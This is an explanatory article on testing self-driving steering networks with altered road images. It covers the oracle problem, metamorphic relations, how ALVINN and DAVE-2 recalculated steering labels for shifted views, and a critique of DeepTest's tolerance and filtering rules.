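# Testing self-driving models with altered road images: when the correct steering changes with the picture

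## How steering networks are trained and tested

A driving network is a neural network that turns camera images into a steering angle, a speed or a planned path. A common way to test one is to alter a stored road image (add rain, move the viewpoint, insert a pedestrian) and compare the network's output with the one the tester expects. This is a frame-level test, which scores outputs for stored images. In a closed-loop test, the outputs move a car and so determine the next image. Frame-level testing with altered images is inexpensive because one recorded drive yields any number of test images, and it is spreading as image generators improve. Song, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, found 91 studies that use generative AI to test driving systems. But the comparison is reliable only if the expected output is correct, and an output that was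 right for the original image may be wrong for the altered one.

The difficulty is greater for steering than for most other things a car computes. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes many automated driving systems as having separate modules for sensing, perception, planning and control. An end-to-end design merges perception, planning and control into one learned model. A box that a perception module might draw around a car stays correct when the weather changes, but a steering angle depends on the whole scene.

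### Learning from a driver's steering angle

DAVE-2, a system from the chip maker NVIDIA, is the standard example of how a network learns to steer. In *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016) mounted three cameras behind a car's windshield and logged the driver's steering from the car's internal data network. By late March 2016, they had collected about 72 hours of driving. They kept only the stretches where the driver stayed in a lane, took ten frames per second, and paired each frame with the steering command of that moment. They stored the command as 1/r, where r is the turning radius in metres, with left turns negative and right turns positive. Driving straight is 0, and a right-hand bend with a radius of 50 metres is 0.02.

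The number attached to an image in this way is its steering label. During training the network proposes a value for each image, and an algorithm adjusts the network's weights to shrink the average squared gap between proposal and label:

L = (1/T) Σ (ŝₜ − sₜ)²

Here sₜ is the driver's steering at moment t, ŝₜ is the network's, and T is the number of moments. Training a network to copy a driver's steering is called imitation learning, and *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) describes it as the dominant approach in the field. DAVE-2 also trained on shifted camera views with recalculated labels, which the next section covers.

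The formula does not measure whether the driver steered well. *Deep Steering* (2017) explicitly follows the convention of treating recorded wheel angles as ground truth, because it takes human driving as the reference for good driving. Bojarski and colleagues asked their drivers to stay attentive and otherwise drive as they usually did. For a simulator that needed the true centre of the lane, the researchers later marked it by hand in each frame, since human drivers do not always keep to it. A steering label therefore includes any drift by the driver at that moment.

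At a junction, the label also depends on where the driver was going. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that the same view can call for going straight, turning left or turning right, so later networks receive a route command along with the image. Even when the route is fixed, the recorded path is only one of several that may be acceptable. In *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration*, Rao, Tang and colleagues (2026) started from the one path in each driving log, bent it smoothly in thousands of ways, and simulated every variant among the logged traffic. They kept a variant only if it scored at least 0.95 out of 1 for driving quality, passed a set of safety and motion checks, and differed by at least 25 centimetres on average from every other path they had kept. This produced 2.61 million acceptable paths for 95,998 scenes, or about 27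 per scene, with a maximum of 32. Many of these closely resemble the human path, and the logged traffic could not react to them, so the count is a poor measure of how many distinct manoeuvres were possible.

*Controlling Steering with Energy-Based Models* (2023) tested networks that can represent several steering options at once, but found the ability useful only at a few intersections along the route. The networks swerved less towards side roads, yet needed no fewer human interventions overall. On an ordinary stretch of road, then, the driver's angle is a reasonable approximation of the correct one. At junctions and around obstacles, several quite different angles are safe, and adding a pedestrian or a parked van to an image of an ordinary road creates the same situation.

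### When the output is a path

Many models from 2025 and 2026 no longer output a steering angle. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists the alternatives: a series of points the car should reach, a profile of speed and curvature over time, direct commands for steering, throttle and brake, or text. Rao and colleagues' planner, for instance, outputs eight positions half a second apart. The model in *DriveMA* (2026) first names a manoeuvre, such as "decelerate, straight", then produces a matching path.

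A separate controller turns the path into steering. The controller in *Bench2Drive-Plan* (2026) steers towards a point roughly 4 metres ahead on the path and calculates the desired speed from the spacing of the points along the path. If two paths differ only beyond the point it steers towards, the current steering angle is the same for both, so a check on steering alone would miss the difference.

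When a model outputs a path, testers must decide which paths count as correct. For *WOD-E2E*, a collection of rare and difficult scenes from the robotaxi company Waymo, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) asked trained raters to score three possible paths per scene from 0 to 10. A model's path earns the full rating of a scored path if it is within 1.0 metre of it sideways and 4.0 metres lengthwise after three seconds, and within 1.8 and 7.2 metres after five. These limits shrink at low speed and are halved below 1.4 metres per second. Across 19 submitted models, closeness to the path the car had driven was only weakly related to a good rating. One model was among the closest to the driven paths but scored below most of the others. In its tests of spoken-style instructions, *Language2Drive* (You, Fan and colleagues, 2026) checks whether the car did what was asked, for example whether it entered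 the left exit of the intersection, instead of comparing its path with a reference path.

These ratings and criteria allow several good answers, but they apply only to the original scene. A path rated 10 may run through a pedestrian whom a tester adds later. The rest of the argument uses steering angles because they are single numbers. For paths, the distance between two paths replaces the difference between two angles.

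### The oracle problem and metamorphic testing

In software testing, an oracle is whatever decides whether an output is right. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues compare every practical oracle with an imaginary one, the ground truth, which always gives the right answer but which nobody can know except in trivial cases. The oracle problem is the difficulty of finding a usable substitute. Zhang, Harman and colleagues (2019) write in *Machine Learning Testing* that the problem is particularly severe in machine learning, because people build such systems to answer questions that have no known answer yet. An altered road image is a clear example, because nobody ever drove through the scene it shows and so no log contains a steering angle for it.

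Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, proposed getting around the problem by deriving new tests from those the program has apparently passed. The sine function, for example, repeats after every full turn, so sin(x) = sin(x + 360°). Suppose a program returns 0.4695 for the sine of 28 degrees, an example from Chen, Poon and colleagues (2021) in *Use of Metamorphic Relations as Knowledge Carriers to Train Deep Neural Networks*. Few people could say whether that is right, but anyone can run the program on 388 degrees and see whether it returns the same number. If it does not, the program is faulty, and the tester has found this out without knowing the sine of 28 degrees.

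The stated link between the two runs is called a metamorphic relation. The 28 degrees are the source input and the 388 degrees are the follow-up input; in driving tests, these are the source image and the follow-up image. The relation doesn't have to be equality. In a search engine, for example, adding a keyword to a query should never increase the number of results (Segura, Fraser and colleagues, *A Survey on Metamorphic Testing*, 2016). Driving tests use both invariance relations, which require the output to stay the same within a tolerance, and expected-change relations, which require it to change in a stated direction or by a stated amount. An example of an expected-change relation is the rule in *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) that a car should slow down when day turns to night.

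Metamorphic testing compares a program's outputs only with each other, so it can miss a program that is consistently wrong. A sine program that returns 0 for every angle passes the test above, and a network that steers straight ahead for every image passes every invariance test of this kind.

Segura and colleagues note that relations can also have preconditions. For example, when Chen, Poon and their co-authors mirrored images of handwritten digits, they could keep the old label only for 0, 1 and 8, because a mirrored 3 is no longer a 3. The sine relation is a theorem that holds for every angle, whereas a relation about roads is somebody's judgement about driving, and its preconditions are much harder to list.

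### What an invariance test assumes

Write i for the source image, τ for the alteration and τ(i) for the follow-up image. Let f be the driving network and f* the correct answer, which is unknown. An invariance test passes the network if

|f(τ(i)) − f(i)| ≤ ε

where ε is the tolerance. Some testers put the recorded steering label in place of f(i), as the developers of DeepTest did, an early tool that altered road images with filters, rotations and shifts. Either way, the test rests on an assumption about the road rather than the network:

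f*(τ(i)) = f*(i)

If the assumption is false and the alteration changes the correct answer by d, a network that is exactly right on both images will also change its output by d. The test will fail that network whenever |d| is greater than ε.

Treating f* as one number is a simplification. When several steering angles are safe, the correct answer is a range, and in front of an obstacle it may be two separate ranges, one for passing on each side. A network that steers left around the obstacle in the source image and right in the follow-up image violates the invariance relation even though both angles are safe.

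### Four kinds of alteration

Alterations can be classified by their effect on the correct answer, f*. Repainting a parked car from red to blue, for example, gives a driver no reason to steer differently, so the correct answer stays the same. Such an alteration is label-preserving, and an invariance test suits it.

Some alterations change the correct steering by a known rule. For example, mirroring an image of an empty one-lane road turns a left-hand bend into a right-hand bend, so the steering label changes sign. This rule must be applied more carefully when the image includes traffic, because the mirrored cars drive on the other side of the road.

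Other alterations change the correct response by an unknown amount. If a pedestrian steps off the kerb, the car should brake, swerve or do both, but how much depends on its speed, the distance to the pedestrian and oncoming traffic, and a single image shows only part of that. The tester may still know the direction of the change, for example that the car should not speed up.

Finally, the altered image may no longer show a possible scene, as when a truck is pasted into the picture so that it hovers above the lane. In that case f*(τ(i)) does not exist, and any verdict on the network's answer is arbitrary. Such an image violates validity, the requirement that the follow-up image show a possible scene for which the expected answer holds.

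*A Digital Twin Framework for Metamorphic Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) divides alterations to the picture into environmental, geometric and semantic changes (roughly weather, perspective and objects), and requires each result to stay within the conditions the driving system is meant for. This helps with validity but doesn't determine whether the correct steering changes. For example, one relation in the framework keeps the steering angle the same when the lane becomes narrower, which is reasonable for a car in the middle of a straight lane, but a car already near the edge has to steer back.

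The same doubt applies to another relation in *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach*, that a car avoiding an obstacle should keep the same steering when the tester adds more road users. Whether it should depends on where those road users are, because keeping the same steering causes a collision if one of them is in the gap the car was aiming for. The kind of relation can also differ between two outputs for the same image. For example, nightfall on a straight, lit road doesn't change the correct steering but lowers the correct speed by an unknown amount.

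### A false alarm and a hidden fault

For example, a source image might show a straight, empty road, with a steering label of 0° and a tolerance of 3°. Three networks all output 0° for this image. A scene mutator, a program that alters driving images or scenes to make new tests, then adds a van parked half in the lane. The correct steering angle might now be 6° to the left, but the tester has not thought about the van and still expects 0°.

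| Network | Answer with the van in place | Verdict if the expected answer is 0° | Verdict if the expected answer is 6° left |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6° left | fail | pass |
| B | 1° left | pass | fail |
| C | 12° left | fail | fail |

Network A steers correctly around the van but fails the test, which is a false alarm. Network B barely reacts and would hit the van, but it passes, an error that *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* calls a miss. Network C swerves much too far and fails under either expectation, so a tester who looked only at C would think the old label was working well. The old label is neither sound nor complete as Barr and colleagues define the terms, because a sound oracle accepts only correct behavior and a complete oracle accepts all correct behavior.

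Changing the tolerance does not fix this. With a tolerance of 7°, network A passes, but so does B, and so would a network that steered 5° to the right. With a tolerance of half a degree, B fails, but A still fails too, as does any network whose steering varies harmlessly between two images.

The error can also enter the training data. Chen and colleagues noted in 2021 that researchers have used follow-up images that caused failures as extra training data. If the image with the van is added with its old label of 0°, training on it will move network A's output towards the one network B already gives.

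## Shifted camera views with recalculated steering: ALVINN and DAVE-2

People who trained driving networks had to think about altered images long before testers did, because wrong labels in the training data damage the network. Around 1990, Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon University was shifting road images and calculating a new steering label for each one. NVIDIA later used the same idea for DAVE-2. Testers can use this calculation to write an expected-change relation that specifies how much the steering should change, although the amount depends on how quickly the car should return to its lane.

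### ALVINN

ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network) was a small driving network that steered a converted Chevrolet van. Its input was an image of 30 by 32 pixels, and its 30 output units represented steering directions from sharp left to sharp right. In *ALVINN*, Pomerleau (1988) trained the first version on simulated road images. Generating them took about six hours of computing, and a network trained on gentle artificial bends steered badly on sharper real ones. He then switched to images from the van's camera, labeled with the human driver's steering.

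A good driver keeps the van in the middle of the road, so the images never show it off-centre and the network gets no examples of how to return. In *Neural Network Vision for Robot Driving*, Pomerleau rejects having the driver swerve on purpose to provide them. Someone would have to switch off learning each time the van left the centre and switch it back on for the return, or the network would learn to leave the road too. Swerving in traffic is also dangerous.

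Pomerleau moved the viewpoint in software. *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes making 14 more images from each original, seven shifted to the left and seven to the right in steps of 0.25 metres. *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes another version, which combined random shifts of up to 1.25 metres with random rotations of up to 6°. Pomerleau gave every new image its own steering label. About five minutes of driving at 4 miles per hour was enough to train a network for one road.

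### Calculating the new steering label

Pomerleau calculated the labels with pure pursuit, a rule for steering towards a point some distance ahead on the desired path. Coulter (1992), in *Implementation of the Pure Pursuit Path Tracking Algorithm*, derives the geometry. Suppose the target point is L metres from the car in a straight line and y metres to one side of the direction in which the car is pointing. The car should follow a circle that starts in its current direction and passes through the target. If the circle has radius r, its centre lies r metres directly to the side of the car. With x for the forward distance to the target, this gives two equations:

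x² + y² = L²

x² + (r − y)² = r²

Expanding the second gives x² + y² = 2ry, so L² = 2ry, and the curvature of the circle is

1/r = 2y/L²

This is already the quantity that DAVE-2 outputs. To get the angle δ of the front wheels, take a simple model of a car with wheelbase W (the distance between the axles) and tyres that do not slip. In this model tan δ = W/r, and so

δ = arctan(2Wy/L²)

For example, take a car with a wheelbase of 2.8 metres on a straight road, aiming at a point 20 metres ahead. If the car moves 0.5 metres to the right, the target is 0.5 metres to its left, and the wheels should turn left by arctan(2 × 2.8 × 0.5 / 400), or about 0.4°. If the car instead turns 5° to the right, the target lies 20 × sin 5° = 1.74 metres to its left, which requires about 1.4°. Both answers depend heavily on the look-ahead distance L:

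| Look-ahead distance L | Correction for a 0.5 m shift | Correction for a 5° turn of the car |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 1.6° | 2.8° |
| 20 m | 0.4° | 1.4° |
| 40 m | 0.1° | 0.7° |

Doubling L, the distance to the target, divides the steering correction for a shift by four but only halves the correction for a turn, because when the car points the wrong way, a more distant target is also farther to its side.

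On a bend, Pomerleau starts from the driver's steering arc and assumes that it leads to a point at the centre of the road ahead. The shift and the turn then add to that point's sideways distance. He found that a look-ahead of two to three seconds of travel worked at speeds from 5 to 55 miles per hour, and compared the result with measurements of human drivers by Reid, Solowka and Billing. At 50 km/h, drivers who were 1 metre off their line steered back along arcs with radii between 511 and 1,194 metres. Pomerleau reports 594 metres for pure pursuit with a look-ahead of 2.3 seconds, but his formula gives about 511 metres for those inputs, matching the sharpest human response. The drivers' radii differed by a factor of more than two, so the calculated label is one of several reasonable answers.

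For DAVE-2, Bojarski and colleagues chose the steering label that would bring the car back to the desired position and direction within two seconds, which is 20 metres at 36 km/h. They do not give their formula, and the direction requirement makes a large difference. In the example above, the pure pursuit arc would bring the car to the target pointing about 3° across the lane. A smooth cubic path that ends at the target and parallel to the lane starts with three times the curvature, so the wheel angle for the 0.5 metre shift becomes 1.2° instead of 0.4°. The correction also depends on speed, because at 72 km/h the car covers 40 metres in two seconds. DAVE-2 received only an image, so two identical views could have corrections that differed by a factor of four between these speeds.

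The direction of the correction is therefore much more certain than its size. If Δ is the calculated correction, a network passes the test when

|f(τ(i)) − f(i) − Δ| ≤ ε

The tolerance ε must be smaller than the size of Δ, or the test will also pass a network that ignores the shift. For a half-metre shift, a tolerance of 3° is too large if the angle is measured at the front wheels. Steering-wheel angles are roughly 15 times larger in a typical car, so the same shift requires about 6° there, and a 3° tolerance could even cause false alarms because L is uncertain. Testers therefore need to know whether the steering label records the front-wheel angle or the steering-wheel angle.

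### Whether the car or the camera has moved

*The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (Bojarski, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes how NVIDIA developed DAVE-2 further under the name PilotNet. The researchers imitated a sideways movement by skewing the part of the image below the horizon, moving each row in proportion to its distance from the horizon. They imitated a turn by moving all pixels left or right by the same amount. An early network trained only on sideways movements drove a small robot along a path for a few tens of metres and then drifted off. The robot stayed on the path once the training also included turns with matching steering corrections.

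However, moving the camera on the car can also cause both changes to the image. If someone knocks the camera so that it points 5° to the right, the picture changes as if the car had turned 5° to the right. The car is still parallel to the lane, so the correct steering is the same as before. A camera mounted half a metre to the right of centre gives the same view of the road as a central camera on a car that is half a metre too far to the right.

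NVIDIA used both interpretations of a shifted view, as a displaced car and as a camera mounted elsewhere on the same car. In the DAVE-2 recordings, the driver's steering was also correct for the side-camera images, because the car itself had not moved. The researchers still labelled those images with the steering for a displaced car, because the finished system would use only the centre camera. For PilotNet, they also transformed images in the same way without changing the label. Their software redraws each image as if it came from a camera in a standard position, so that the network can work in cars with different camera mountings. The desired path stays the same because they measure it from the car's rear axle.

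A network that receives a single image, and no information about the camera's mounting, cannot satisfy both expectations, because the same input would require different outputs. A test that requires unchanged steering after the camera is knocked out of position checks whether the whole system detects and corrects the misalignment. A fair test has to include the calibration software, or at least a series of images from which the system can work out the car's direction of travel relative to the camera.

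When the picture rotates about its centre, which is called roll, the correct steering also depends on what caused the rotation. If a loose bracket has let the camera tilt, the correct steering does not change. If the car's body leans on its suspension, the wheels are still in the same place on the road, so the correct steering is almost the same. On a road that slopes sideways, the driver may have to steer slightly uphill to go straight, by an amount that a single image does not show. Rotating the whole image does not reproduce this case, because the road tilts with the car and only the background appears rotated. DeepTest kept the old steering label after shifts and rotations, which is right if the camera moved but generally wrong if the car shifted or turned in its lane.

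Work on camera replacement assumes that the car has not moved, so the correct steering stays the same. Von Stein, Wang and Elbaum (2024), in *Automated Generation of Transformations to Mitigate Sensor Hardware Migration in ADS*, list real replacements, such as Waymo's change from an ordinary lens to a fisheye lens. A network trained on images from the old camera may steer very differently with the new one. Their tool, PreFixer, uses recordings from both cameras, mounted close together, to train a second network that converts each new image into one like the old camera's. The training penalises differences in both the pixels and the driving network's steering.

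*Improving Robustness of DNN-Dependent ADS* (Von Stein, 2024) reports a test of PreFixer in a driving simulator with a re-implemented DAVE-2. With the original camera, the car completed all ten 100-metre stretches of road. With a changed camera and PreFixer, it travelled 87.2 to 93.0 metres on average, depending on the change. The changes affected the lens, focus and resolution, so the test gives little evidence about a camera in a new position. PreFixer also uses the old network's steering as its reference, so it would preserve any mistakes that network makes.

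### Mirror images

Mirroring an image and reversing the sign of its steering label is simpler than recalculating steering for a shifted view, because it requires no look-ahead distance. *Affordable Modular Autonomous Vehicle Development Platform* (2020) applied this method to randomly selected training images. The new label is exact as long as nothing in the scene depends on the side of the road.

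Markings usually distinguish the left side of a road from the right. When Pomerleau trained ALVINN on a two-lane highway, the network developed detectors for the yellow line down the centre and the white line along the right edge. In a mirrored image the yellow line is on the right, which on an American two-lane road means the car is in the oncoming lane. Training with the mirrored steering label would teach the network to stay there, and a test using that label would fail a network that steered back to the correct side. Mirroring also changes the meaning of arrows and "keep right" signs, and if a network receives route commands, "turn left" must be changed to "turn right".

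The mirror rule is much safer on an unmarked dirt road. Pomerleau trained a network on a real road of this kind, with a ditch on the right. The network drove well in that direction, but on the way back, with the ditch on the left, it swerved from one side of the road to the other. The road's edges were faint, so the network had come to rely on the position of the ditch. A test with mirrored images might well have revealed this before the return trip.

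### Errors in the redrawn view

A recalculated label is correct only if the new image matches the camera shift used to calculate it. ALVINN and DAVE-2 both treated the ground as flat. When a camera H metres above the road moves sideways by s metres, a point at distance Z should move across the image by an amount proportional to s/Z. If the point is h metres above the ground, the flat-road method treats it as a piece of road farther away, at a distance of ZH/(H − h), and moves it by only (H − h)/H of the correct amount. A point at half the camera's height moves half as far as it should, and anything at or above the camera's height does not move. Upright objects such as utility poles therefore lean in the redrawn image.

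The formula also applies to hills. If the camera is 1.5 metres above the road and the road has risen by 0.3 metres at the target point, the image there shows only 80% of the intended shift, but the label is calculated for the full shift. Pomerleau considered hills and dips too small to matter, and in 2016 Bojarski and colleagues found that distorted objects caused no great problem in training. Such distortions matter more in a test, because a network may respond to a distorted car instead of to the shift. Testers could copy a check used by the PilotNet team. Bojarski and colleagues moved a real camera between two known positions, transformed an image from one position into the view from the other, and subtracted the result from the real image taken there. Values near zero showed that the transformation was working.

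A newer method replaces the flat-ground assumption with an estimated distance for every pixel. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan and colleagues, 2025) describes its use at comma.ai, which develops driver-assistance software. Errors in the estimates still distort the picture. If an object's estimated distance is 25% too large, for example, the object moves only 80% as far as it should. The software also has to invent whatever the original view hid, and it cannot reproduce how reflections and lights would look from the new position, which is a particular problem at night. The method also assumes a static scene, although a neighbouring driver might react if the car swerved. To limit these errors, the researchers typically keep the camera shift below 4 metres.

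Image errors that grow with the shift can also reveal the steering label. Pomerleau noticed this when filling in strips of road outside the original view. His first method smeared the lane markings sideways at the edge of the picture, and the network learned to steer by the length of these smears, which were absent on real drives. He then extended the markings parallel to the van's direction, and average steering error on 100 real images fell from 3.5 to 2.2 output units (37%).

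NVIDIA ran into the same problem in 2019. Its simulator redraws recorded video from the simulated car's position, and the networks' results in the simulator kept improving while their driving on real roads became less stable. Bojarski and colleagues found that networks trained only to stay in their lane were making perfect lane changes in the simulator when the human driver in the recording had changed lanes. The networks were following the human's path because the images were least distorted there.

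To measure the effect, the researchers recorded the same highway twice, once with the driver near the left edge of the lane and once near the right. A network unaffected by the distortions should take the same lane position in both simulations, which scores 0%, while one that copies the driver's offset scores 100%. Networks trained on human paths often scored above 50%. The scores fell below 5% when the researchers used the marked lane centre as the label, because the drivers' random deviations from the centre weakened the link between distortion and label. The same problem could affect a frame-level test, so testers should avoid redrawing images with the method that produced the training data.

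### Learning the correction from the recorded drive

Goff and colleagues use a separate network, rather than a formula with a fixed look-ahead distance, to decide how the displaced car should steer. This network receives part of the recording from a few seconds later and predicts a path from the car's current position to where the human driver ended up. A model of the car then converts the path into curvature and acceleration. As in Pomerleau's method, the target comes from the human drive, but a learned path replaces the single arc. They also add noise during training to limit how much information about each image reaches the steering part of the driving network, so that the network relies less on distortions.

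Three versions of this driving network were trained differently: one only on recorded drives, one on redrawn views, and one inside a world model, a network that generates the next video frame in response to the car's movement. In a simulator, the version trained only on recordings returned to a good lane position in 5 of 24 scenarios, while the other two succeeded in all 24. On recorded drives, however, it had the lowest average path error, at 0.361, compared with 0.369 for the redrawn-view version and 0.394 for the world-model version, so a frame-level test on unaltered images would have ranked the version that performed worst in the simulator first. The two versions trained on displaced views later steered real cars on about 87,000 trips in openpilot, comma.ai's driver-assistance system.

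The world model avoids the leaning poles of the flat-road method, but the size of the movement in its images is less certain. When the researchers commanded a sideways movement of 0.5 metres, the generated video showed a smaller one on average. A steering label calculated for 0.5 metres would be too large for such an image, and a tester would find this error harder to notice than a leaning pole.

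## Filters, rotations and shifts with the old steering label: DeepTest

DeepTest shifted and rotated road images much as Pomerleau and NVIDIA had done, but kept the steering label of the source image. Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017) built it at the University of Virginia and Columbia University, and to their knowledge it was the first systematic, automated tool for testing driving networks. They reported 6,339 errors in three networks that had done well in a public competition. How many of these errors were real depends on whether the original label was still correct and how large a deviation counts as an error. They decided both partly from the average error of the networks they were testing.

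### Nine alterations

The source images came from a recorded drive that Udacity, an online school, published for a competition to predict steering angles. The three networks, Rambo, Chauffeur and Epoch, had finished second, third and sixth. Epoch calculates a steering angle from a single image, Chauffeur from the last 100 images, and Rambo from the differences between three consecutive images.

| Alteration | Range |
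|---|---|
| Brightness | add 10 to 100 to every pixel value |
| Contrast | multiply every pixel value by 1.2 to 3.0 |
| Blur | ten filter settings |
| Shift | 10 to 100 pixels, sideways and vertically at once |
| Rotation | 3° to 30° |
| Horizontal shear | factor of 0.1 to 1.0 |
| Scale | factor of 1.5 to 6 |
| Rain | Photoshop filters |
| Fog | Photoshop filters |

Tian and colleagues expected the steering to stay about the same under any lighting, weather or blur. They expected the same for small shifts, rotations, shears and changes of scale, but several of the ranges in the table are not small. The images measure 640 by 480 pixels, so a shift of 100 pixels moves the picture by about a sixth of its width and a fifth of its height. The software also fills the empty strips and corners with black, and real camera images would not have these black areas.

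A shear moves each row of the picture sideways in proportion to its distance from the top. This combines NVIDIA's skew for a displaced car with its uniform sideways movement for a turned one, so a sheared image looks like the view from a car that is both out of position and pointing the wrong way. On a flat road, the shear factor equals the car's displacement divided by the height of the camera. With a camera 1.5 metres above the road, a factor of 0.1 imitates a displacement of 15 centimetres, and a factor of 1.0 imitates 1.5 metres. A car that followed the old steering label would then continue out of its lane.

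Scaling the images barely affected Chauffeur because the search script that accompanies the paper, ARiSE-Lab's *DeepTest*, undoes the enlargement. One function enlarges the whole image, and the next shrinks it to 320 by 240 pixels before Chauffeur receives it. The published results fit this explanation, since scaling activated a median of one extra neuron in Chauffeur's image-processing part and produced no reported errors. The script for Epoch removes the top 200 rows of an altered image before shrinking it. Those rows are 42% of a normal image but only 28% of one enlarged by half, so Epoch would see more sky than usual. This difference in cropping may have caused the ten scaling errors reported for Epoch.

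### The tolerance

Tian and colleagues considered requiring identical outputs for the source image and the follow-up image, but expected many false alarms and settled on a looser rule:

(θ̂ᵢ − θₜᵢ)² ≤ λ · MSEorig

Here θ̂ᵢ is the human driver's steering label for source image i, and θₜᵢ is the network's output for the altered image. MSEorig is the network's mean squared error on the unaltered images, and λ is a multiplier that the tester chooses.

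The left side of this formula does not include the network's output for source image i, so the rule does not measure how much the alteration changed the steering. Suppose the label is 0° and the tolerance is 14°. A network that steers 10° left on the source image and 10° right on the altered one passes, even though the alteration changed its steering by 20°. A network that steers 15° left on both images fails, although its steering did not change.

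Chauffeur's mean squared error was 0.06, and the main results use λ = 5, so the tolerance (the largest permitted error) is √(5 × 0.06), or about 0.55. According to Tian and colleagues, the steering angles are divided by 25, so 1 stands for 25° at the front wheels. If the 0.06 is in these units, the tolerance is 13.7°.

That is a very large error for a car on a road. With the 2.8-metre wheelbase used earlier, front wheels turned by 13.7° put the car on a circle with a radius of about 11.5 metres, and it would be a metre off its line within 5 metres. In *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021) plotted the labels from the competition's test drive and treated any angle above 3° as a real bend. A network could steer straight through many of those bends and still pass. Fog or a tilted camera affects every image in a row, whereas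 an error on a single image might do little harm because each image lasts only a twentieth of a second in this recording.

The 13.7° figure depends on an assumption about units that may be wrong. Ul Haq and colleagues give Chauffeur's published competition score as a root mean squared error of 0.058, which rounds to the 0.06 that Tian and colleagues list as a mean squared error. If 0.06 is the root mean squared error, the mean squared error is 0.0036 and the tolerance falls to 3.4°, unless Tian and colleagues put 0.06 into the formula anyway, in which case it stays at 13.7°. The published code is another reason for doubt, because the script that extracts the labels stores the raw steering wheel angle without dividing by 25. Robotics software usually records such angles in radians.

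| What the 0.06 might be | Tolerance at λ = 5 |
|---|---|
| Mean squared error, with 1 = 25° | 13.7° at the front wheels |
| Root mean squared error, with 1 = 25° | 3.4° at the front wheels |
| Mean squared error, in radians at the steering wheel | 31° at the steering wheel, roughly 2° at the front wheels |

A tolerance of 2° or 3° would be reasonable for many tests, but 13.7° would miss most of the steering corrections calculated for ALVINN and DAVE-2. Anyone who reuses the rule should state the tolerance in degrees.

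Whatever the units, the tolerance grows with the network's own error. At λ = 5, and on the first reading of the units, the tolerance is 12.5° for Rambo, 13.7° for Chauffeur and 17.7° for Epoch, the least accurate of the three. Epoch also had the fewest reported errors, with 393 compared with 1,092 for Chauffeur and 4,854 for Rambo. Some of that difference may reflect real robustness, but Epoch also had the advantage of a wider tolerance.

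### Choosing which alterations keep the label

Tian and colleagues knew that the old label could fail. They write that after a rotation of, say, 30 degrees, it is hard to define the correct steering automatically without knowing what the image contains. To reduce false alarms, they kept only those alterations that satisfied a second condition:

|MSE(trans, param) − MSEorg| ≤ ε

The first term is the network's mean squared error on all images altered in one way, such as rotation by 12°, measured against the old labels. If this error differs from the error on the original images by more than ε, the researchers leave out that alteration entirely.

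The reasoning is that if the old labels were wrong, the network's error would rise. However, the error also rises when the labels are right and the network steers badly, which is what a test is supposed to find. Take a brightness setting that leaves the correct steering unchanged, with an original error of 0.06 and ε = 0.03. Suppose the network fails on 5% of 1,000 images, with an average squared error of 0.41 on those (the average that Tian and colleagues report for failing images), and its error stays at 0.06 on the rest. The overall error is 0.078, so DeepTest keeps the setting and the tester sees 50 failures. If the network fails on 10% of the images, the overall error is 0.095, so DeepTest discards the setting and the tester sees none of the 100 failures.

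The filter can also keep an alteration whose labels are wrong. If a network does not respond to a sideways shift that requires a steering correction, its outputs stay close to the old labels and its error barely changes. The filter then treats the shift as label-preserving, so the network passes without making the correction.

This makes a lack of reported errors hard to interpret. Rotation produced 13 reported errors in Epoch and none in Chauffeur or Rambo. Those two networks may have handled rotated images well, or they may have handled them so badly that the filter removed every setting that would have revealed the errors. To tell whether an alteration leaves the steering label correct, a tester has to examine the road scene or work out the geometry rather than rely on the errors of the network under test.

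DeepTest did not apply the filter to rain, fog or the images from its guided search, which chains alterations together. For rain and fog, Tian and colleagues assumed that the steering should stay the same, which is sensible on most roads, though the same assumption would not be sensible for speed. For the guided search, they had no single alteration to filter by.

### What the tests found

The table below gives the results for λ = 5 and ε = 0.03. "Simple" covers the seven alterations other than rain and fog, and the last column gives the failures that the researchers later judged to be false alarms.

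| Test | Chauffeur | Epoch | Rambo | Total | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 152 | 129 | 49 | 330 | 27 |
| Rain | 650 | 64 | 27 | 741 | 23 |
| Fog | 201 | 135 | 4,112 | 4,448 | 34 |
| Guided search | 89 | 65 | 666 | 820 | 46 |
| All | 1,092 | 393 | 4,854 | 6,339 | 130 |

The running text of the paper swaps the totals for rain and fog, but its tables agree with each other.

Almost two thirds of all reported errors, 4,112 of them, come from one network, Rambo, in fog. Rambo works from the differences between consecutive images, and fog makes those differences fainter. That might fully explain the failures, in which case they all come from a single fault. The fault would still be worth knowing about if the fog looked realistic, but DeepRoad's developers, who built a later tool, disputed that it did.

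Changes to brightness, contrast and blur account for 228 of the 330 errors found with simple alterations. The old steering label is probably still correct for these changes as long as the road stays visible. The other 102 errors come from shifts, rotations, shears and changes of scale, for which the old label may be wrong.

The counts depend heavily on λ. The table below fixes ε at 0.03 for the simple alterations and shows the tolerance for Chauffeur, assuming that 1 stands for 25°.

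| λ | Tolerance | Simple | Rain | Fog | Guided search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.1° | 23,391 | 6,133 | 9,018 | 1,148 |
| 2 | 8.7° | 6,778 | 2,650 | 6,503 | 1,026 |
| 3 | 10.6° | 2,414 | 1,483 | 5,452 | 930 |
| 5 | 13.7° | 330 | 741 | 4,448 | 820 |
| 7 | 16.2° | 89 | 287 | 3,732 | 721 |
| 10 | 19.4° | 3 | 63 | 2,801 | 597 |

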